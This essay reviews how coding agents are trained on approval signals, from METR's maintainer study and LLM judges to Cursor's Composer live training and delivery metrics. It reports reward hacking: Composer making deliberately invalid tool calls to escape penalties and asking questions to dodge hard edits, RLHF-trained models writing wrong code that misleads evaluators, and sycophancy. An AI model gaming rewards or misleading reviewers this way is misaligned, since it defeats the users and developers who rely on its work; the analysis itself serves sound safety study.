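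These are correlations, and large changes may also contain defects that are harder to find. But they suggest how an agent could win approval without doing better work. A reward for approval is the same whether the reviewer glanced at 2,000 lines or read 20 carefully. If reviewers tend to approve patches they can't understand, training will favour such patches. Developers can reduce this risk by setting tasks that need only small changes and limiting how many patches each person reviews in a day.

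### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study that compared test results with maintainers' approval of the same patches. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

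The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an agent had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. The patches included 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 32 of these (68%).

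METR divided each agent's approval rate by the 68% baseline, because reviewers who turn down about a third of accepted human work will also turn down some good work by agents. If maintainers would approve an agent's patches for 34% of issues, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. Every human patch passes the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

After this adjustment, approval averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with about 35 points without it. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* sums up the result in its title.

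The adjustment assumes that maintainers never approve bad patches. If they approved 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an approval rate of 34% would mean that (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 41%, of the patches were good, not the 50% that the adjustment gives. METR did not measure how often maintainers approved bad work, but research on code review suggests the rate is above zero.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

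- The patch did not solve the problem, or the solution had bugs.
- It damaged other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false positives in the ordinary sense, since the tests accepted software that didn't work. The third is a failure on something the tests weren't designed to measure. The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

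METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes if it meant maintainer approval. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks. The evidence that approval is rising more slowly than test scores is also weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it fell to 4.1, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

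METR leaves open the possibility that the agents could write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR also thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covered only 95 issues from one benchmark. Becker said models are improving fast enough to close gaps of this size quickly, and the models in the study are now more than a year old.

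Several details of the set-up could have affected the result. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made agents look worse. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more tests that rejected correct work, but the audit covered only hard tasks.

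### Approval as a noisy reward

With only 47 patches, the true rate behind the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Even at 80%, approval would be a much noisier reward than a test suite, which normally gives the same patch the same result every time.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at an issue, all as good as the human fixes, and each has an independent 68% chance of approval. A consistent grader would give all eight the same reward, and the model would not change. There is about a 95% chance that these reviewers would approve some attempts but not others. If they approve five, each of those gets an advantage of 0.43 and each of the other three gets −0.71. The training program then makes those three patches less likely, even though they are as good as the other five.

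Random errors by reviewers mainly slow learning, as random errors in tests do. If three people judge each patch independently and the majority decides, the approval rate for good patches rises only from 68% to about 76%, while the cost of review triples.

Reviewers' consistent preferences are a bigger problem. The adjusted gap between tests and approval was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the projects and how much from the maintainers. An agent trained on one strict maintainer's verdicts would learn that person's tastes along with good engineering.

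A graded score would preserve more information than a yes-or-no decision. The maintainers considered the human patches 90% ready to merge on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% ready. Many of the rejected patches therefore needed only small changes. METR found a similar gap between agents and people when it counted patches as successful if they were more than 80% ready, so the overall result doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting patches over minor details.

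Noise does much less harm in an evaluation, where an average over a few hundred patches can be fairly precise even if individual verdicts are unreliable.

### Training a model to win approval

Reviewers may also become less accurate once a model has learned what they look for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training a second model to predict people's ratings and using its predictions as the reward.

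For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train such a model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

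Ten students with programming experience then judged programs that the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Wen and colleagues checked the students' verdicts against the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

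Student evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model's training, but the programs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the extra approvals. The model's wrong programs had become harder to judge. They contained fewer obvious mistakes, were less clearly organised, and often passed every test that the evaluator thought to write. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program although it passed only 26.8% of the full tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

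Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious flaws in that experiment. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model in training received such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1, supplied the full story and made some smaller corrections, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

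This failed replication covers one of the two question-answering set-ups and involved no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found problems with it too. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Those limits probably can't explain the whole result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, training did make the model more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less.

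The programming result is therefore reasonable evidence that a reward based on reviewers' habits can teach a model to exploit those habits, though the size of the effect is doubtful. Both studies used short tasks and small models from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how often current agents mislead the people who review their patches.

Few dispute that the general problem can occur. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to feel like a "god" and a "prophet". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains why approval is prone to this kind of failure. Raters can't tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way unless somebody checks the sources, and people collecting ratings tend to skip that laborious step. Similarly, reviewers can't tell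 whether a patch described as "fully tested" really was unless somebody checks.

### Rubrics and interactive judges

Maintainers can't judge every attempt in a large training run, so developers use language models as reviewers. The Qwen team's paper *The Verification Horizon* rates tests as fairly robust but narrow. It rates model judges as better at capturing what the user wants, but warns that an improving agent can learn to exploit them.

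The team's first model judge scored websites built by coding agents. Tests are poorly suited to this because a page can run without errors and still look terrible. The judge used the code and screenshots to score each site against a rubric, a list of specific things to check. The rubrics averaged about 26 items per task. The largest share covered whether the page's features worked, and the rest covered things such as content, appearance and layout. Rubrics also helped people agree with one another, partly by making them less likely to prefer an attractive page that didn't work.

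The team tested the rubric judge on 671 tasks and eight models. Its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on which Qwen model was the judge. But in direct comparisons, it agreed with the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may account for some of the disagreement.

Both results can be true because a judge's errors average out over many tasks. Suppose a judge picks the better of two websites only 55% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 671 tasks, it would still give the better model more wins more than 99% of the time. That is good enough for evaluating whole models, but training relies on comparisons between individual attempts at the same task, where this judge would be wrong 45% of the time. In Qwen's study, the judge with the higher rank correlation agreed with people less often on individual comparisons,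 so a developer who chose a training judge by rank correlation might pick the wrong one.

When the team used static judges like these as a reward, models learned to write longer and longer code for page styling and behaviour, because the judges scored longer code higher. Rewarding lines of code creates the same problem, but here the reward for length was unintended and came from a bias in the judges.

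The team's next version tries out the page before scoring it:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, then plans a list of actions such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. A program carries out those actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model compares the recording and the code with the rubric and gives a score.

In training, this interactive judge produced better results than the static ones, and code length stayed stable. Extra code doesn't help if it changes nothing that happens on the page. In a separate experiment, the team used the judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples. The resulting model scored 84 on an internal test with human graders, compared with 78 for a model without this extra training. That is better evidence than a higher score from the judge itself, but the team didn't compare the model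 with one trained on a static judge's choices.

The interactive judge plans all its actions in advance, so it can't investigate something odd that appears halfway through. A judge that decided each step as it went could do so, but it would cost more and make more compounding errors. An agent could learn to build pages that respond well to the likely clicks and break on the others, much as agents special-case visible tests.

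### Reward models that read the agent's work

Another kind of model reviewer predicts whether a patch is right without running it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one to read an agent's whole trajectory and output "yes" if the agent had resolved the issue and "no" otherwise. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

Shum and colleagues combined the score with test results. A patch that passed the tests received 1 plus the score, and one that failed received only the score. An attempt the agent never finished lost half a point. Since the score can't exceed 1, a failing patch can't receive more than a passing one. But when all eight attempts at an issue fail, the score still distinguishes them, so the agent can learn from issues it would learn nothing from under the standard recipe.

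| Reward | SWE-bench Verified issues solved after training |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8% |
| Tests and model score | 54.8% |

The gain is modest, at 15 of 500 issues. When the model's score was the only reward, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off at a worse result than with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues suspect that errors in the unchecked scores caused the worse result.

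A reward model can also be useful when it isn't used to train the agent. When SWE-RM picked the most promising of 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 74.6% of the issues, up from 67.0% with one attempt.

However, a model that is good at selecting the best attempt isn't necessarily a good source of reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that improved results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when used to select attempts. When used for training, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training also uses the scores of the others.

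The second model was worse at telling right attempts from wrong ones across the whole range, and its scores were less well calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts scored at 0.9, for example, are right. Agents trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual issues, compared with 33.3% for those trained on tests alone.

Reward models also need enough training examples to choose reliably among many attempts. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse patches when they had more attempts to choose from, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to score highest. Even the finished SWE-RM would give a wrong attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max a higher score than a right one about 23% of the time.

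SWE-RM is also less independent of the tests than a human reviewer is. Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by running tests, so it learned to predict test results, including any wrong ones. It may detect that an agent never looked at the relevant file, but nothing in its training rewards it for scoring readable code higher. None of these results shows that maintainers would approve more of the patches.

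### The case for model reviewers

*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, partly because human review was never as good at finding bugs as its universal use implies. A model reviewer can read every file in a large change and doesn't tire after many reviews. It can also judge all eight attempts at each issue in a full training run, which would take human maintainers years. Gabor and colleagues found that model judges were better than hidden tests at spotting cheating, at least in short programs.

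These arguments are strong for a reviewer that only comments on patches. Its mistakes are a nuisance, but people and tests may still catch what it misses. The arguments are weaker when the reviewer's approval is used as a reward, because training reinforces whatever gets approved. A favourable description can fool a human reviewer as well as a model, as it did one judge in ImpossibleBench, but a model judge would repeat the mistake throughout training.

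The two Qwen judges ranked agents in nearly the same order, but their agreement is only limited evidence that the rankings are sound, because models from one family may share biases, such as favoring long code. Checking some of the verdicts with a different developer's model would make shared biases easier to find.

Tests with planted errors can also give misleading results. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise faulty programs. It was almost perfect on programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty ones, but hardly better than chance on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had learned to mislead by itself.

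Developers therefore need to check a judge against the current output of the agent it grades. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. To tell when a judge needs replacing, maintainers can review a random sample of 100 patches it approved at each stage of training. At 15 minutes a patch, that takes 25 hours per stage. If the maintainers reject 10 of the patches early in training and 30 later, the agent is probably learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

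## Live feedback from users: Cursor's Composer

Asking maintainers to review patches is slow and expensive. A company that sells a coding tool gets judgements for free, because its customers accept, edit, undo and complain about the tool's work as they use it. Companies first used these reactions to tune code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Cursor and Alibaba's Qwen team have since used them to train coding agents.

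### Acceptance rate in code completion

GitHub Copilot shows a suggestion in grey text, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records to find which usage measure best predicted how productive Copilot's users felt. The measures included acceptance rate and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after periods of up to ten minutes.

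Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the survey answers, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. This surprised the GitHub researchers, but they found it reasonable in hindsight. A rough suggestion that gives the programmer a useful template may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research* (2022) also reports that users didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point.

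A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Feeling productive is also different from being productive. Ziegler and colleagues cite a small study in which Copilot had no measurable effect on how long people took to finish a task, although they liked using it.

Acceptance also depends on when developers are working and how experienced they are. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Cursor reports a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's completion tool and senior developers were more likely to accept it from the agent.

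### Showing fewer and shorter suggestions

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that the programmer would probably reject. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, estimated the effect from the Copilot records of 535 programmers at Microsoft. They trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to choose which suggestions to hide. It selected 52.9% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

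Mozannar and colleagues calculated that hiding these suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate. Their figures imply about 38%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. Hiding 529 would have removed 46 of the accepted ones, leaving 179 accepted out of 471. Programmers would have seen 483 fewer unwanted suggestions, but they would also have accepted less code.

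Shorter suggestions also raise the acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and show the parts one after the other. Suppose programmers accept 30 out of 100 suggestions. If the tool shows the halves separately, they accept both halves of those 30 and reject the first half of the other 70. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46% (60 out of 130), although the programmers accept the same code.

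Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance would give such fragments high scores. They gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring version for more than 60 problems ended within the first fifth of the full text. For at least 40 problems it was a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so the size of this bias is uncertain. But figures from the software company Zoominfo are consistent with it. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so accepted suggestions were shorter on average than rejected ones.

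Cursor applied reinforcement learning directly to acceptance in Tab, its completion tool. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's real formula also takes the size of the suggestion into account, which should make splitting less profitable.

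The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 in the same situations and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but someone who saw only the 28% figure might think the model had become much better at writing code.

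### Code that users keep

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub later began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, meaning the amount of suggested text that stays in the user's code. Its new model delivered 20% more of these characters, with a 12% higher acceptance rate.

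Counting characters instead encourages a model to write too much. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured long completions and added too many comments, so the company penalised unnecessary comments. A comment doesn't affect how the program runs, so a busy user may well leave it in.

GitHub probably lost very little information in the switch, even though acceptance had predicted users' opinions better than retention did in 2022. In the data of Ziegler and colleagues, perceived productivity had a correlation of 0.24 with acceptance and 0.22 with the share of all displayed suggestions that stayed mostly unchanged for ten minutes. Retention looked useless only when calculated as a share of accepted suggestions, because that leaves out every suggestion the user rejected.

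Cursor uses a similar measure for agents, the "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. A language model also reads the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error report. Cursor uses both measures to compare versions of the software around the model. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising conversations made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

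### Composer's five-hour training cycle

Composer is the model that Cursor trained for its coding agent. The training described here took place before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Composer learns mainly from simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that Cursor added feedback from real sessions because a simulation can reproduce the user's computer fairly well, but reproducing the user is much harder. Real requests are also less precise than benchmark tasks. In *Composer 2 Technical Report*, requests from the daily work of Cursor's engineers had a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmark tasks.

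The live training repeats a cycle:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own benchmarks to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

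A cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because feedback on an older version may concern behaviour the model no longer shows, and training on it makes over-optimisation more likely. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a great many sessions. The standard recipe compares eight attempts at the same task, but the training program can't do this because a user normally sees only one answer to a request.

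Cursor tested the result by giving some users the retrained version of Composer 1.5 and others the previous one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check of the code. An agent can raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting only safe ones, and the results don't include how many edits Composer made.

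### Two hacks and their repairs

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, and never received the penalty.

Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure, and 0 for a discarded attempt. If it has a 30% chance of success, trying has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. The model therefore does better by deliberately failing in a way that gets the attempt discarded. The same is true for every task where its chance of success is below 50%.

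The training program discarded examples with broken tool calls, so it never rewarded those calls directly. But it penalised honest attempts at hard tasks, which made those attempts less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely. Staff at the employment office Peter Blau studied exploited the same kind of gap by destroying records of interviews that had not led to a referral.

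Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now scores −1, so a real attempt, at −0.4, is better.

This repair doesn't do much about accidental errors in long tasks. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one is invalid, the reward for the whole task hardly changes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method. The training program inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that step only.

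Composer's second hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but Composer also learned to use questions to put off difficult work.

Jackson and colleagues haven't published the formula, but they say its incentive never reversed. Penalizing bad edits without rewarding good ones would have this effect. Suppose a bad edit scores −1, while a good edit and a question both score 0. Even with a 90% chance of success, an edit scores −0.1 on average, so asking is always at least as good. If a good edit scores 1 instead, editing is better than asking when the chance of success is above 50%. Also scoring a question −0.2 would lower that threshold to 40%.

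Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but deliberately, because a completion tool should suggest nothing when it can't guess what the programmer wants. An agent that only asks questions, however, leaves the job undone. Cursor noticed that Composer's editing rate was falling steeply and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

### Whether users are harder to fool than a benchmark

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting data to calculating the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with, because users who need working software will notice that something is wrong, whereas cheating on a benchmark just earns the model a higher score. Each attempted hack then shows developers a flaw in the training system.

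This is convincing for some of the hacks that work on tests. Code that recognises the test inputs will fail as soon as someone uses the program normally. Live work also rarely has a known answer hidden nearby. In one of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, by contrast, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed, and it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Jain adds in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that live tests catch output that looks correct to an automatic grader but works less well for developers.

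But the argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Both of Composer's hacks broke that condition. A broken call or a pointless question from the agent may annoy the user, but the annoyance had no effect on training if the reward left it out.

Users can also judge only what they have seen so far. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many faults take weeks to surface, and Xia and Miller were still counting bug fixes to agents' code after 180 days. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of projects that adopted Cursor, points out that a high acceptance rate for individual changes doesn't show whether quality declines over months of use. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result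 instead of a single edit. That would help with incomplete work but not with faults that appear after the user has moved on.

Some users don't read the code at all. *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production* carries a sponsored note about a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, in which only 48% said they always check AI-written code before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this result, but if the figure is roughly right, many edits survive because nobody looked at them. Reading the code may not be enough either, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong programs even though they could run them.

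Flattery is another risk, though it has not been documented in Composer. An agent that confidently reports success may get fewer complaints than one that says it is unsure about an edge case. A user who believes the report will move on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz's method treats as a sign of satisfaction. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that training on approval can produce flattery in conversation. A developer could check for it in a coding agent by comparing the agent's reports to users with the results of independent tests.

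### Qwen's training on users' replies

The Qwen team used recorded rather than live feedback. *The Verification Horizon* describes 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous response. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose "neutral" when in doubt.

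Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. People rarely praise an assistant that has done its job and usually just make their next request. Of the negative replies, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% were about misunderstandings.

The labelling model also recorded whether each verdict was fair, since a user may reject work that followed the instructions. But the training formulas use only the positive, neutral and negative labels, so an unfair complaint counts as much as a fair one unless the team removes it before training.

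The team compared three ways to train on the same conversations. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every response equally. A weighted version gives approved responses a little more influence and criticised ones a little less. The third method, Span-KTO, makes criticised responses less likely. For each response S it calculates

r = log π(S) − log π<sub>0</sub>(S)

where π(S) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response and π<sub>0</sub>(S) is the probability before training. Training pushes r up for approved responses and down for criticised ones, relative to a running average. If the model becomes half as likely to produce a criticised response, r for that response is about −0.69. The model still learns to imitate the neutral responses.

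| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (private) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% |

The largest gain was 13.3 points on Aone-bench, the company's internal software engineering benchmark. On OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions, the weighted version already reached 67.0%, so Span-KTO added almost nothing. Span-KTO beat the weighted version by much more on SWE-bench Verified, where weighting gained only 1 point.

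With plain fine-tuning, the model averaged 41.8% across three SWE-bench benchmarks. Giving criticised responses no weight lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A criticised response may still contain many sensible steps, such as finding the right file before making a bad edit.

Span-KTO also changed how the model behaved when it failed. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks it didn't solve, a model judge rated it 34.5% better on efficiency and 26.5% better on communication than the model with plain fine-tuning. Test scores wouldn't show this difference, because both models would get zero on those tasks.

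These results are stronger evidence of better coding than Cursor's live comparison is, because the team trained on users' opinions but measured success with benchmarks that don't depend on those opinions. However, the results cover engineers at a single company, and the team compared the best version from each method, which may overstate how well all three work. The training data was also fixed, so the model couldn't influence what users said, and the experiment didn't test whether the labels would stay reliable in live training. The Qwen team leaves live training on users' replies for future work.

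## Delivery metrics and time saved

Users react to an edit within hours, usually before anyone knows how well the software will work over time. Companies also measure later outcomes, such as how often a team releases software, how often a release breaks something, and how much time a tool saves.

### The DORA measures

The best-known delivery measures come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google bought in 2018. They count deployments, which put changes into the version of the software that people use.

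| Measure | What it records | How to improve the number without improving delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often a team puts changes into use | Split one release into five |
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to having it in use | Keep work on a private computer and commit it just before release |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that cause a fault needing immediate repair | Record incidents as ordinary bugs or planned maintenance |
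| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failed deployment | Open the incident record late or close it early |

Splitting releases can improve both deployment frequency and failure rate, even though failures are tracked alongside speed to stop teams from looking good by rushing. Suppose a team makes 100 deployments a month and 10 fail, a failure rate of 10%. If it splits each deployment into five and the same 10 faults occur, its failure rate falls to 2% of 500 deployments, but users still suffer 10 failures. Splitting isn't always gaming, since small releases are easier to review and undo, and DORA encourages them for that reason.

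The main evidence for the measures comes from surveys. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Organisations with the best delivery figures were about twice as likely to exceed their goals for profit, market share and productivity. Fast teams also tended to be more stable, although many managers had assumed that speed reduces reliability.

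Respondents reported both their team's delivery and their company's success, so people who think well of their employer may have rated both highly. Successful companies can also afford better tools, which would also produce a correlation between delivery and success. Faster teams aren't always more stable. In DORA's 2024 report, "high" performers deployed more often than "medium" performers, but 20% of their changes failed, compared with 10% for the medium group.

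DORA's surveys also suggest that AI affects delivery speed and stability differently. In the 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stability. In the 2025 report, it was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. A company tracking only deployment frequency would have missed the lower stability.

Delivery measures can also show when extra code isn't reaching users. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the code developers wrote but not the software companies shipped. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) describes review as the next bottleneck. In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) reject the amount of generated code as a measure of success and prefer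 indicators such as lead time, defect density and maintainability.

DORA warns against using its measures as targets. An agent that controlled its own releases could easily split them into smaller ones, and an agent that wrote the incident reports could decide what counted as a failure.

### SPACE and the McKinsey dispute

*Pandemic Programming* (Ralph, Baltes and colleagues, 2020) defines productivity as the amount of work done per unit of time, and points out that a developer's work, unlike time, is hard to measure. Some researchers therefore choose different metrics for different goals, while others reject the idea of measuring productivity altogether.

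Forsgren, Storey and colleagues (2021) took the first approach in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*. The name stands for five dimensions:

- **Satisfaction and well-being**, such as whether developers would recommend their team.
- **Performance**, meaning the results of the work, such as reliability.
- **Activity**, such as counts of commits or reviews.
- **Communication and collaboration**, such as how quickly newcomers learn the project.
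- **Efficiency and flow**, such as how long developers can work without interruption.

"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends measuring at least three dimensions and including at least one survey measure. If commits double while satisfaction and reliability fall, the commit count alone would be misleading. The paper argues for a way to choose measures but does not test whether companies that adopt it make better decisions. Using several measures also doesn't prevent gaming. Staff at the employment office Peter Blau studied gamed its system even after it expanded to eight measures.

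In August 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, which proposed adding McKinsey's own measures to DORA and SPACE, some of which assess individuals. One of these, "contribution analysis", examines how much each person contributes to the team's list of planned work. McKinsey said that nearly 20 companies had used the approach, and that early results included 20% to 30% fewer customer-reported defects. It did not compare these companies with similar ones that hadn't used the approach.

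In *Measuring developer productivity? A response to McKinsey*, Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for engineers, divided work into effort, output, outcome and impact. For the login fault, these might be the hours spent coding, the patch, users logging in safely, and fewer customers leaving. They argued that McKinsey's measures mostly captured effort and output, which are the easiest to collect and to game. They accepted that executives have good reason to want accountability from engineers, since sales and recruiting teams already report results, but advised measuring the outcomes and impact of whole teams.

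*The Worst Programmer I Know* (2023), by the software consultant Dan North, describes how his company credited developers with points for each task they finished. One developer, Tim Mackinnon, scored zero week after week because he spent his days helping colleagues with their tasks and never took his own. North refused to remove him, and the company stopped using individual scores. This is one consultant's recollection, but it shows a real gap in individual measures, which can miss help given to colleagues. Coding agents would have the same problem if each were rewarded only for the tasks it completed, because none would gain by repairing another's patch.

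### METR's 2025 trial

Time saved seems easier to measure, because a company can compare how long similar tasks take with and without AI. But if developers choose when to use AI, they may use it on easier tasks. In a trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on each task.

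1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.
2. Before each assignment, they predicted how long the task would take with and without AI.
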